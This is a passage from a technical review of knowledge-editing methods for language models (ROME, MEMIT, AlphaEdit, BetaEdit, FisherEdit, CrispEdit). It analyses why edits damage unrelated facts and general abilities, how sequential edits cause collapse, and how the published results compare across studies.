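Hu and colleagues computed p between 128 subjects in 11 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Most values were close to zero, and they were generally closer in larger models, but every layer of every model had some overlap. In the first layer of GPT-J, p was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. If an edit there changes Mayakovsky's native language to French, the model also gives French as Bukovsky's. The pair "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had a p of 1.00. These cases are probably extreme because the model has barely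 combined the end of a name with what precedes it by the first layer. ROME normally edits a later layer.

Two facts about the same subject nearly always have overlapping keys, because ROME takes the key from the subject's last token. In a prompt such as "Pierre Curie was born in", that token comes before the words that show which fact is being asked for. An edit to Curie's profession therefore changes the block's output almost as much for a prompt about his birthplace as for one about his profession, and the later layers have to distinguish the two. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) reports that when two edits to GPT-J concerned the same subject, their keys had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit was much less likely to remain effective after the second than when the subjects differed.

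Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, measured this imbalance in networks they had trained on artificial facts about 200 entities. After a ROME edit, the networks kept their original answers to only 17–57% of other questions about the same subject, but to at least 99% of questions about the same relation and a different subject.

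### Representation shattering

Overlapping keys explain how an edit reaches other facts, but not which edits do the most harm. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) propose that models place related entities on a manifold and that an edit distorts it, an effect they call representation shattering. They expect more distortion when the new answer lies further from the old one.

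To test the idea, Nishi and colleagues built an artificial world whose correct arrangement they knew. It has 2,048 entities and three cyclic orders, each of which places all the entities around a ring in its own random sequence. Each ring has eight relations, which lead from an entity to those one, two, three and four places away in each direction, so there are 24 relations in total. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through this world, written as an entity, a relation, the entity it leads to, and so on.

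They tested the model in three ways:

- **Direct recall** covers facts that appeared in training.
- **Logical inference** covers reversed facts. If B comes right after A, then A comes right before B, even if training included only the first statement.
- **Compositional inference** covers pairs of relations that the model had not seen combined, such as two places clockwise and then three places back.

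Before any edit, the model scored 94–99% on the first two tests and 79–94% on the third, depending on the ring. Its activations also formed rings.

Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to make two kinds of edit. A corrective edit replaces a wrong answer the model had learned with the right one. A counterfactual edit replaces a right answer with an entity one to four places away from it, and they made 25 of these at each distance. For each edit, one ring contained the edited fact, the second supplied facts that an editing method can use to protect existing knowledge, and the third was used only for testing. The rings took turns in these roles. Their sequences are independent, so an edit in one ring should not change any answer in the other two.

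The table shows the average number of percentage points lost.

| Test | Corrective | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall, edited ring | 22.0 | 1.5 | 67.0 | 77.1 | 77.9 |
| Direct recall, protected ring | 22.6 | 1.9 | 66.7 | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| Direct recall, test ring | 21.8 | 1.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| Logical inference, test ring | 22.0 | 1.8 | 67.3 | 76.3 | 78.2 |
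| Compositional inference, test ring | 31.7 | 6.7 | 74.9 | 81.4 | 80.6 |

Correcting one mistake lowered the model's direct recall by about 22 points. Corrective edits bring the model's facts closer to the true arrangement, so contradictions between facts can't explain that loss. For counterfactual edits, the loss jumps between distances 1 and 2 and then levels off. It is also almost the same in all three rings, so the damage was not limited to facts near the edited one.

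### Measuring the distortion

To measure shattering, Nishi and colleagues record the distance between the activations of every pair of entities. Let D be the table of these distances before the edit and D\* the same table afterwards. The distortion is

R = ‖D\* − D‖ / ‖D‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries.

Suppose three entities lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2. The distances between them are 1, 2 and 1. If the last entity moves to 3, the distances become 1, 3 and 2, so two of them have grown by 1. Each distance appears twice in the table, which gives

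R = √(2 × (0² + 1² + 1²)) / √(2 × (1² + 2² + 1²)) = 2 / 3.46 = 0.58

R can rise even when the points keep their shape. If the last two entities swap places, R is again 0.58, although the points still occupy 0, 1 and 2. Nishi and colleagues intended this, because each entity should keep its own position. R is also 1 if the points spread out to 0, 2 and 4, even though their relative distances are unchanged. If an edit adds the same vector to every activation, R is 0, although such a shift can do serious damage, as the steering results showed.

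Across the corrective edits, distortion correlated strongly with accuracy loss (r² = 0.905). For counterfactual edits, average distortion in the test ring rose from 1.84 at distance 1 to 21.89, 26.52 and 28.68 at the next three distances. Nishi and colleagues give no unit for these values. They may be percentages, because a plain ratio of 1.84 would mean that distances between representations changed by nearly twice their original size while direct recall fell by less than 2 points. The paper's drawings of broken rings are weaker evidence than these numbers, because the edited model's answers determine which entities appear in the drawings.

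Distortion and damage are more weakly related for methods that came after ROME. With MEMIT, which can insert many facts at once, average distortion in the test ring fell from 8.35 to 7.70 between distances 3 and 4, while the loss of direct recall rose from 64 to 70 points. AlphaEdit, a later method, showed the same pattern. Distortion also differed far more between methods than damage did. At distance 2, ROME caused about three times as much distortion as MEMIT, but the loss of direct recall was 67 points with ROME and 52 with MEMIT.

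These losses are probably so large in good part because the model is small. Its activations have only 24 dimensions, so the keys for 2,048 entities must overlap far more than in a full-sized language model. Takahashi and colleagues used the same editing method on deeper networks with a tenth as many entities, and facts about other subjects hardly changed. A single ROME edit also left GPT-2 XL's answers for similar subjects mostly intact. The experiment shows that an edit can disrupt a whole arrangement of facts, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in practice.

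### Months, Mamba and cities

Nishi and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose representations of the months form a ring. They used MEMIT to insert false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. For example, the prompt "January is followed eight months later by the month of" should continue with "September". The edits changed this to "August" at distance 1, "July" at distance 2 and "June" at distance 3. They made 36 edits at each distance, one for each combination of starting month and interval, in batches of four.

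They then tested the edited models on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU, with step-by-step reasoning. As the edit distance rose from 1 to 3, accuracy gradually declined and the ring of months in layer 19 became more distorted.

This result connects the edits to performance on MMLU, an ordinary capability test, but it covers only three distances, and each edited model had gone through nine successive batches. Few MMLU questions depend on the order of the months, so it is unclear why a broken ring would make the model worse at the rest. More likely, the same weight changes damaged the ring and the other abilities separately. Researchers could test this by comparing the month edits with edits on another topic that change the weights by the same amount.

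The effect also occurs in Mamba, a language model that, unlike transformers, processes text without attention. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) had already adapted ROME to it, since any matrix that multiplies a vector can serve as a table of keys and values. Nishi and colleagues repeated their month edits in Mamba 2.8B, and distortion again rose with distance. They could not run MMLU-Redux on this model because it was not trained to follow instructions, so the experiment did not measure capability loss.

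They also tested edits to tree-shaped knowledge, using five European countries and the five largest cities in each. No clear tree appeared in the activations of GPT-2 XL, so they defined edit distance by how far apart the countries lay in a simplified map of the activations. On that map, Spain is closer to France than the United Kingdom is, and moving Paris to the United Kingdom caused more distortion than moving it to Spain. On average across the 25 cities, moving a city to the furthest country caused 1.15 times as much distortion as moving it to the closest.

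That is a small difference, and averaging ratios exaggerates it. If the further move doubled the distortion for one city and halved it for another, the average ratio would be 1.25, even though neither move was worse overall. The comparison of cities also measured only distortion, not what else the model had lost.

### Distance or size?

Nishi and colleagues argue that choosing a more distant answer comes close to changing the geometry directly, which would make their results evidence that shattering causes the loss. They do not claim formal proof. The main difficulty with this argument is that a more distant answer may also require a larger change to the weights.

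In ROME's formula, k\* and C do not depend on the new answer, so for a given subject the size of the weight change is proportional to the length of v\* − Wk\*, the difference between the new value and the old one. If a distant answer needs a value twice as far from the old one, the edit shifts the output for every overlapping key twice as far. Distortion and damage could then both grow with distance simply because the edit is larger.

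Takahashi and colleagues measured how far an edit moved the subject's activation at the edited layer, which is almost the same as the length of v\* − Wk\*. Edits that moved it further tended to reduce accuracy more in five of their six models, with rank correlations from 0.30 to 0.71. In the sixth, the correlation was about zero. Where a few entities had far more facts than the rest, the number of facts about the edited subject predicted the loss better than the distance did, with correlations of 0.82–0.94. This is partly because the damage falls mostly on facts about the edited subject, so more facts can be lost when the subject has more of them.

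An experiment could separate distance from size by comparing two edits to the same fact:

1. Choose one wrong answer close to the original and one far from it.
2. Compute ROME's value for the far answer and record the length of v\* − Wk\*.
3. Search for a value that produces the near answer and has the same length of change. The two edits then have the same key, the same overlaps and the same size.
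4. Check that both edits succeed, then compare the damage in the rings that neither edit should affect.

If the far edit still does more damage than a near edit of the same size, distance matters too; otherwise size is enough to explain the damage. A third edit of the same size in a random direction would show how much harm comes from size alone. Researchers could also test whether distortion causes the loss of accuracy or is only a symptom, by adding a penalty for changing the distances between entities during the edit. If distortion is the cause, accuracy should recover, provided the edit is as large and as successful as before.

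The direction of the shift may complicate even this comparison. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) divide the change an edit causes along each direction by the activations' normal variation in that direction. A shift of 0.1 is small where the normal variation is 10, but ten times the normal variation where that variation is 0.01. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single edit often changed activations by more than their normal variation in many directions. Ren and colleagues note that this shows relative fragility, not that the directions carry meaning.

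### Which facts should change?

An edit to one fact should also change the facts that depend on it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) gives the example of the footballer Lionel Messi joining a new team, which may also change the league he plays in and the country he lives in. Similarly, moving Rome from Italy to France would change the country of the Colosseum and perhaps the language that Romans speak. The paper calls these further changes ripple effects and says a good edit should produce them. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses the same term for unwanted changes to other facts, and says that editing methods should eliminate them completely.

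*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) divides the facts around an edit into those that should change with it and those that should stay the same. When the president of the United States changes, the first lady should change too, but the capital, currency and continent should not. The two groups need separate tests, because a benchmark that counts every changed answer as damage would penalise the model for updating the first lady.

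An edit often has no single correct set of consequences. Suppose one of the artificial rings has the order A, B, C, D and an edit places C directly after A. B and C may have swapped places, or B may have moved elsewhere, and each possibility changes different facts. This ambiguity does not account for the edited models' failures, because either possibility would change only a few dozen of the ring's 16,384 facts and none in the other rings. The problem is harder for real knowledge. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) lists 12 open problems with the task and proposes judging edits against what a rational agent would believe after updating its probabilities on the new evidence.

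Current methods fall well short of that standard. *SUIT* (2025) tested three editing methods on 100 single edits about well-known subjects, and facts that followed logically from the edit changed correctly only 19–26% of the time. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) suggests a reason. It finds that an edit spreads most easily to facts that depend on the weights in a similar way, even when those facts are logically unrelated to the edit or contradict it.

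Methods that aim to protect the geometry also face this problem. *ManiEdit* (2026), which builds on the work of Nishi and colleagues, divides the manifold into a region that the edit should move and one that it should leave in place. This division depends on correctly deciding which facts belong in each region. A method that freezes every distance between entities may block changes that the new fact requires.

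For some uses, the simplest solution is to leave the weights unchanged and look up the new fact when it is relevant to a prompt. Ren and colleagues found that a basic retrieval system outperformed every weight-editing method they tested, under all the conditions they tried.

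## Making many edits in sequence

Facts keep changing, so a developer who edits a model's weights rarely needs just one edit. In sequential editing, each edit modifies the weights left by earlier edits, so small side effects can add up and new edits can overwrite old ones.

Meng and colleagues scored ROME on edited statements, paraphrases of them, and statements about similar subjects. Later studies call these scores efficacy, generalisation and specificity. Each measures only how often the correct answer is more probable than one alternative, so a model that writes nonsense can still score about 50%. Researchers also test the model's other capabilities, often with GLUE, a set of language tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive.

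### How the damage builds up

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied ROME to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time, using four sets of 1,000 facts. At first nearly every edit succeeded, while specificity, retention of earlier edits and scores on four GLUE tasks slowly declined. Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model lose almost all its earlier edits and fail the GLUE tasks, and prevented further edits from adding new facts. These disabling edits changed the edited layer's weights about 400 times as much as normal edits.

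The cause was an inconsistency in ROME's published code, as Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli found in *Rebuilding ROME* (2024). Let k be the key that ROME averages over several texts, and k° the key from the prompt alone. ROME's formula uses k throughout, but the code mixed the two:

Δ = (v − Wk°)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k°)

When both keys in the denominator are the same, the denominator is a kind of squared length and stays well above zero for any key of ordinary size. When the keys differ, it can come close to zero, which makes the edit very large. For example, if C is the identity matrix, k is (1, 0) and k° is (0.1, 0.995), the denominator is 0.1, whereas it would be 1 if both keys were k. The edit is then ten times larger for the same change in output.

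The table shows the results of 5,000 edits to GPT-J, all using the averaged key. The edits were made either separately on fresh copies of the model or one after another on the same copy.

| ROME code | Edits made | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Separately | 99.9% | 96.3% | 75.8% |
| Original | In sequence | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% |
| Corrected | Separately | 99.7% | 99.1% | 80.6% |
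| Corrected | In sequence | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% |

The correction prevented the sudden collapse but not the gradual damage. Specificity was still 21 points lower in sequence than for separate edits.

The weights also grow. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, added up the absolute values of the entries in GPT-2 XL's edited matrix. Over a sequence of edits, this total rose by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT, but changed by at most 0.27% with ordinary fine-tuning. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that the norm also rises when fine-tuning repeatedly updates one small part of a model. In Llama 3 8B, according to *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025), the norms of the edited matrices increased with every edit, growing to more than ten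 times their original size with MEMIT and about twice with AlphaEdit.

This growth may cause the damage or merely accompany it. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) provides evidence that it is a cause, because controlling the norm delayed degradation more than fourfold on average. Xu, Ma and colleagues set some columns of each update to zero and found that the model's internal representations of facts moved back towards the originals, but this changes an edit's direction as well as its size. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) tracked the leading singular vectors of Llama 3's weights over 10,000 AlphaEdit edits. The vectors gradually rotated away from their original directions until the highest similarity was below 0.3, and GLUE scores collapsed in much the same pattern. Size and direction change together in these experiments,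 so their effects are hard to separate.

### Many facts in one calculation

MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced, inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. In each layer, the new keys form the columns of a matrix K₁ and their target values form V₁. K₀ and V₀ hold the keys and values of facts to preserve, usually a sample of 100,000 from Wikipedia. MEMIT looks for the weight change Δ that minimises

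‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

The first term is the error on the new facts, the second is the disturbance to the preserved ones, and λ sets the balance. Since WK₀ already equals V₀, the second term is simply λ‖ΔK₀‖². The solution is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

where R = V₁ − WK₁ is the change in output that the new facts need. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME has the same two goals but requires the new value to be exact, while MEMIT allows some error in it.

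Suppose the preserved keys are (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), the new key is (0.6, 0.8) and λ is 1. MEMIT then produces 74% of the wanted change in the new key's output. It also shifts the output for (1, 0) by 15% of the wanted change and the output for (0, 0.5) by 41%. Some compromise is unavoidable because the preserved keys span the plane, so only Δ = 0 would leave both of their outputs unchanged.

Facts in the same batch can also interfere with each other. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, inserted facts in English into Llama 3.1 8B and computed how the edits acted on the keys of the same facts in other languages. The combined influence of the other facts in the batch was 4–5 times as strong as that of the matching facts in German, and 8–20 times as strong in Hindi and Urdu.

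### Projecting edits away from old facts

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the penalty on disturbing preserved facts with a strict constraint, ΔK₀ = 0. Under this constraint, the layer's output for every preserved key stays exactly the same, however large Δ is. Every row of Δ must be perpendicular to all the preserved keys, and the paper calls the set of such directions the null space.

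To find it, AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. These are perpendicular directions, and each has an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the preserved keys extend along it. AlphaEdit keeps the directions with an eigenvalue of zero as the columns of a matrix U and computes the projector P = UUᵀ. Multiplying a vector by P removes the part that lies along the preserved keys. For any Δ, therefore,

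(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ = V₀

Suppose the only key to preserve is (1, 0), which belongs to an old fact, and the new fact has the key k = (0.6, 0.8). If r is the change in output that the new fact needs, a plain rank-one edit is Δ = rkᵀ. Because k has length 1, this edit changes the output for k by exactly r, but it also changes the output for the old fact's key by 0.6r.

The projector removes the first coordinate, so Pk = (0, 0.8), and the projected edit is

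Δ = r(Pk)ᵀ / ‖Pk‖² = r(0, 1.25)

The output for k still changes by r, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and the output for (1, 0) doesn't change at all. But the edit is larger: if r has length 1, the norm rises from 1 to 1.25. In general, the norm is 1 divided by the length of the part of k outside the protected direction. If that part has length 0.1, the norm is 10, and the output for any unprotected key that points the same way as that part will change far more than it would under the plain edit.

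AlphaEdit limits the size of its edits with a penalty. It adds another penalty for disturbing the keys of earlier edits, K_p, and minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

In the example, with no earlier edits, the size penalty reduces the change for k from 100% to 39% of what the new fact needs. When only 0.1 of the key lies outside the protected direction, the change falls to 1%. These percentages are illustrative because real keys differ in length, but in general, an edit for a new key that closely resembles old ones must be either large or weak.

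Fang and colleagues tested 2,000 CounterFact edits, in batches of 100:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Unedited | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 16.2% | 18.6% | 83.1% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% |

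On six language tasks, including MMLU, Llama kept its original performance through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, while its scores fell close to zero after 2,000 edits with the other methods. AlphaEdit still lowered Llama's specificity by 22 points, so the edits affected similar subjects. The projection protects only the directions that the sampled keys occupy, and a similar subject's key may extend outside them.

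### Repeating the experiments

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran the official code on the original three models and obtained nearly the same efficacy, generalisation and specificity after 2,000 edits. They could not reproduce the scores for written text, partly because the code that generates text was probably faulty. When they replaced that code, the unedited models' scores came closer to the published ones, but the edited models still produced incoherent text. They could not tell whether AlphaEdit or a remaining fault was responsible. If AlphaEdit was responsible, a model can give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one on almost every test prompt and still have lost the ability to write coherently.

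The method worked well on Qwen2.5 3B and two small Llama 3.2 models but not on Phi-3 or Gemma 2 2B, where efficacy was below 50%. Phi-3's efficacy was already 46% before any edits, so the test could barely distinguish its true answers from false ones. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Gemma's extra normalisation rescales the change AlphaEdit calculated.

They also continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact.

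| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

A broken model would score 48% by chance, so that score doesn't mean that half the edits survived. After 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, had fallen from over 0.8 to below 0.1. The model also became worse at distinguishing unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

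### Leaks and earlier edits

AlphaEdit's guarantee depends on a null space that real models don't have. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) explains that the preserved keys normally extend at least slightly in every direction, so no eigenvalue is exactly zero. In practice, AlphaEdit treats every eigenvalue below a small cutoff, such as 0.02, as zero.

In the worked example, suppose a second preserved key is (0, 0.1). Its eigenvalue is 0.01, which is below the cutoff, so the projector stays the same. The projected edit r(0, 1.25) changes this key's output by 0.125r. One such change may be harmless, but a long sequence of edits can produce thousands. In Llama 3 8B, the total disturbance to preserved facts grew throughout 2,000 AlphaEdit edits and was often greater than with MEMIT. This is possible because AlphaEdit drops MEMIT's penalty on disturbing preserved keys and relies on the projector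 instead.

Liu and colleagues also found that protecting earlier edits preserves general abilities. When each calculation included the keys of earlier edits, efficacy was 95.6% and Llama's MMLU score was 59.8 after 2,000 edits made one at a time. Without those keys, efficacy was 0% and the MMLU score was 10.

Overlapping edits reinforce each other. Suppose one edit changes the output for (1, 0) by r, and the next must change the output for (0.6, 0.8) by a further r. Two plain edits add up to r(1.6, 0.8), which has a norm of 1.79 if r has length 1, and they overshoot the target for (1, 0) by 60%. If the second edit leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged, the total is r(1, 1.25), with a smaller norm of 1.60, even though the second edit is larger than the plain one. Liu and colleagues prove that including earlier edits reduces the total weight change as long as the edits do not oppose each other.

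Their experiments also suggest that the benefit isn't just due to smaller edits. Doubling λ in MEMIT, or replacing the keys of earlier edits with random ones, reduced the total weight change somewhat but made the edits less successful. Limiting damage without weakening the edits required the actual keys from earlier edits.

BetaEdit restores the penalty on preserved keys and recalculates the projector every 1,000 edits so that it also covers earlier edits. The next table shows its efficacy on CounterFact with edits made one at a time, counting an edit as successful only if the new answer is the most probable of all possible answers. All three methods took earlier edits into account.

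| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 5,000 | 85.3% | 0% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2% | 82.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5,000 | 87.1% | 0% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 73.2% |

Llama's MMLU score fell only from 60.1 after 300 BetaEdit edits to 57.4 after 10,000. Specificity, which measures its answers about similar subjects, fell more, from 21.8% to 10.2% under the same strict standard. If either of BetaEdit's two additions was missing, Llama had already collapsed by 5,000 edits.

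BetaEdit depends on each edit having a distinct key. CounterFact suits it because every edit concerns a different subject. Liu and colleagues also tested keys taken from the last word of the prompt instead of the subject. That word is often a common one such as "is", and Llama's efficacy was 54.7% after 300 edits and zero after 2,000. Several edits to one subject would cause a similar problem.

### Matching a single large batch

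A simple way to stop edits accumulating is to recalculate all of them together from the original weights whenever a new one arrives. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that Llama 3 8B remained usable after 10,000 edits in a single batch, whereas sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000.

They also derived a sequential update that gives the same result as the batch. With MEMIT's objective, it is

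new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹

where k and v are the new fact's key and target value, and A is λK₀K₀ᵀ plus kkᵀ for every edit so far, including the new one. Storing A avoids having to store all the earlier keys. The match is exact only if each key and target is the one the batch would have used, and rounding errors can build up over a long sequence.

The paper also derives upper limits on how large the weights can become. If the calculation for each edit leaves out the others, the limit rises in proportion to the number of edits. If it includes earlier keys, the matrix it inverts keeps growing, so the hundredth edit can be only about a hundredth as large as the first. The limit then rises like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which reaches only 9.8 after 10,000 terms. For the batch and its sequential equivalent, the limit doesn't rise at all. These limits are worst cases that assume keys cover every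 direction, so they don't predict actual growth, but they match the order in which the methods fail. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) studies another route to stability, normalising updates with running statistics from the stream of edits. In theory, this keeps the updates' norms bounded and makes them nearly perpendicular to each other.

### Does the projector do the work?

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, question whether AlphaEdit's projector has much effect. In Llama 3 8B, only a few dozen of the thousands of directions had eigenvalues above the default cutoff, so the projector was almost the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. When they switched the projector off and kept the size penalty, efficacy, generalisation and specificity stayed nearly the same across most penalty strengths.

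The size penalty mattered far more. With a strength of 0.00001, the updates grew with each batch of edits, by many orders of magnitude over the whole sequence, and the model collapsed. At 0.001 and above, the updates stayed bounded and the exact strength made little difference. Between 0.001 and 1, the average of the three scores varied by less than two points on each of three models.

Yang and colleagues also lowered the cutoff so that the projector protected more directions. Specificity improved, but efficacy and generalisation fell sharply because, as the worked example shows, removing more directions leaves less of the new key for the edit to use.

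This agrees with BetaEdit's account of leaks. A projector that blocks only a few dozen directions still lets edits change all the weaker ones, but blocking many more makes new facts hard to insert.

FisherEdit has no projector. It keeps AlphaEdit's terms for new facts and earlier edits, and penalises each weight according to its importance:

penalty = λ Σ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ²

Fᵢⱼ estimates a weight's Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. Yang and colleagues run the original model on 1,000 MMLU questions. For each question, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight, which is how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. Fᵢⱼ is the average of the squared gradients.

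The formula comes from the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions. With no edit, the divergence is zero. Zero is also its lowest possible value, so its slope there is zero too. For a small edit, the first term that matters is therefore the squared one:

KL divergence ≈ ½ Σ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ²

This version ignores interactions between weights because a matrix of all the interactions would be far too large to store. Suppose two weights have Fisher values of 4 and 1. Changing the first by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.02, and changing the second by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.005. The second weight can move twice as far as the first for the same penalty.

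FisherEdit thus uses a different geometry from AlphaEdit. It measures an edit by its estimated effect on the model's final predictions, whereas AlphaEdit measures how much the edit changes one layer's output for preserved keys. Oozeer and colleagues applied the same idea to activations by penalizing steering paths wherever the output changes quickly.

The next table compares three ways of limiting edits to Llama 3 8B after 975 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. All three use a penalty strength of 0.001.

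| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal penalty on all weights, no projector | 99.9% | 91.0% | 72.2% |
| AlphaEdit (equal penalty with projector) | 99.9% | 90.8% | 75.0% |
| FisherEdit | 99.9% | 90.9% | 75.7% |

These figures do not fully support the claim that the projector contributes little. If the runs are otherwise alike, the projector adds 2.7 points of specificity and the Fisher weights add 3.5. Both gains are small compared with the collapse when the size penalty is too weak. FisherEdit's lead over AlphaEdit also depends on the order of the edits. Over three reshuffled runs, with AlphaEdit at its default strength, FisherEdit led by only 0.2 points on specificity but by 2.5 on generalisation.

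FisherEdit seems to protect general abilities better than AlphaEdit. With FisherEdit, Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000, while AlphaEdit caused a larger increase and noticeable losses on coding and expert-level science questions. FisherEdit also took 18 minutes to prepare, compared with almost 11 hours for AlphaEdit. But Yang and colleagues tested only up to about 1,000 edits, well before AlphaEdit collapses, so their results do not show whether FisherEdit would collapse by 10,000.

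### Constraining the loss directly

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) defines preservation by what the model can do, instead of by the output of one layer. It measures the model's loss on a set of texts chosen to represent the abilities to keep. An edit should make the new facts probable while leaving this loss almost unchanged.

The loss rises steeply when the weights move in some directions and hardly at all in others. Curvature measures this steepness. CrispEdit uses it in four steps:

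1. Estimate the curvature of the capability loss around the original weights.
2. Rank the directions by curvature and mark the steepest ones, which together account for a chosen share of the total.
3. Compute the gradient that would make the new facts more probable.
4. Remove the part of the gradient that lies along the marked directions, update the weights, and repeat from step 3.

A language model's full curvature matrix would be too large to work with, so CrispEdit uses an approximation called K-FAC, which builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices. A developer can compute these matrices once and reuse them, after which 3,000 edits take about six minutes on one graphics processor.

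Ikram and colleagues prove that any edit allowed by AlphaEdit's exact null space also has no curvature penalty in their framework. If an edit leaves a layer's output unchanged on all the capability texts, it can't affect the loss on them. The reverse isn't true, because later layers may be insensitive to a change in that output, as with Grant and colleagues' behaviourally null shifts. CrispEdit can therefore use a wider range of edits to insert new facts.

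AlphaEdit's default cutoff leaves nearly every direction open to edits, so excessive restriction is unlikely to explain its failures in practice. The conclusion that AlphaEdit is too restrictive does hold for the exact null space.

In tests on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, CrispEdit inserted facts successfully and lowered scores by less than 1% on average across capability tests that included MMLU, GSM8K and a test of following instructions. The researchers also had the edited models write their full answers themselves. Many earlier tests supplied the correct beginning of the answer, which can make a weak edit look successful.

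CrispEdit is closely related to FisherEdit because, for the standard loss on next-token predictions, its curvature matrix is the same as the Fisher information matrix. CrispEdit blocks changes in the directions of highest curvature and accounts for some interactions between weights, while FisherEdit treats weights separately and penalizes changes without forbidding any. Yang and colleagues argue that blocking whole directions can remove part of what an edit needs, but the twelve methods they tested against did not include CrispEdit.

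### Why AlphaEdit scores both 99% and 0%

The published results for AlphaEdit appear to conflict because the studies tested it differently. The figures below are all for Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, and every calculation took earlier edits into account.

| Study | Edits | Edits per batch | New answer must beat | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 975 | 100 | The old answer | 99.8% |
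| Fang and colleagues | 2,000 | 100 | The old answer | 98.9% |
| Suresh and Hariharan | 5,000 | 100 | The old answer | 49.0% |
| Liu and colleagues (*BetaEdit*) | 300 | 1 | All other answers | 97.3% |
| Liu and colleagues (*BetaEdit*) | 5,000 | 1 | All other answers | 0% |

AlphaEdit works in all the shorter tests but fails in both of the longer ones. The scores in those two failures differ because the studies define success differently. A broken model gets about half the questions right when there are only two answers to compare, but almost none when the new answer must rank above every alternative.

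Batch size probably matters too. Two thousand edits in batches of 100 change the weights only 20 times, while 5,000 single edits change them 5,000 times. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 single edits, though it handles that many easily in batches of 100. But Suresh and Hariharan's Llama failed after only 50 batches, so the number of facts must matter as well. A direct test would insert the same facts and vary only the batch size.

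The use of earlier edits may also explain part of AlphaEdit's original lead over MEMIT. When Liu and colleagues gave both methods the keys of earlier edits, MEMIT lasted through more edits than AlphaEdit on Llama and Qwen3. Fang and colleagues' reported MEMIT scores look more like those of a version without these keys, although the MEMIT formula in their paper includes a term for earlier edits.

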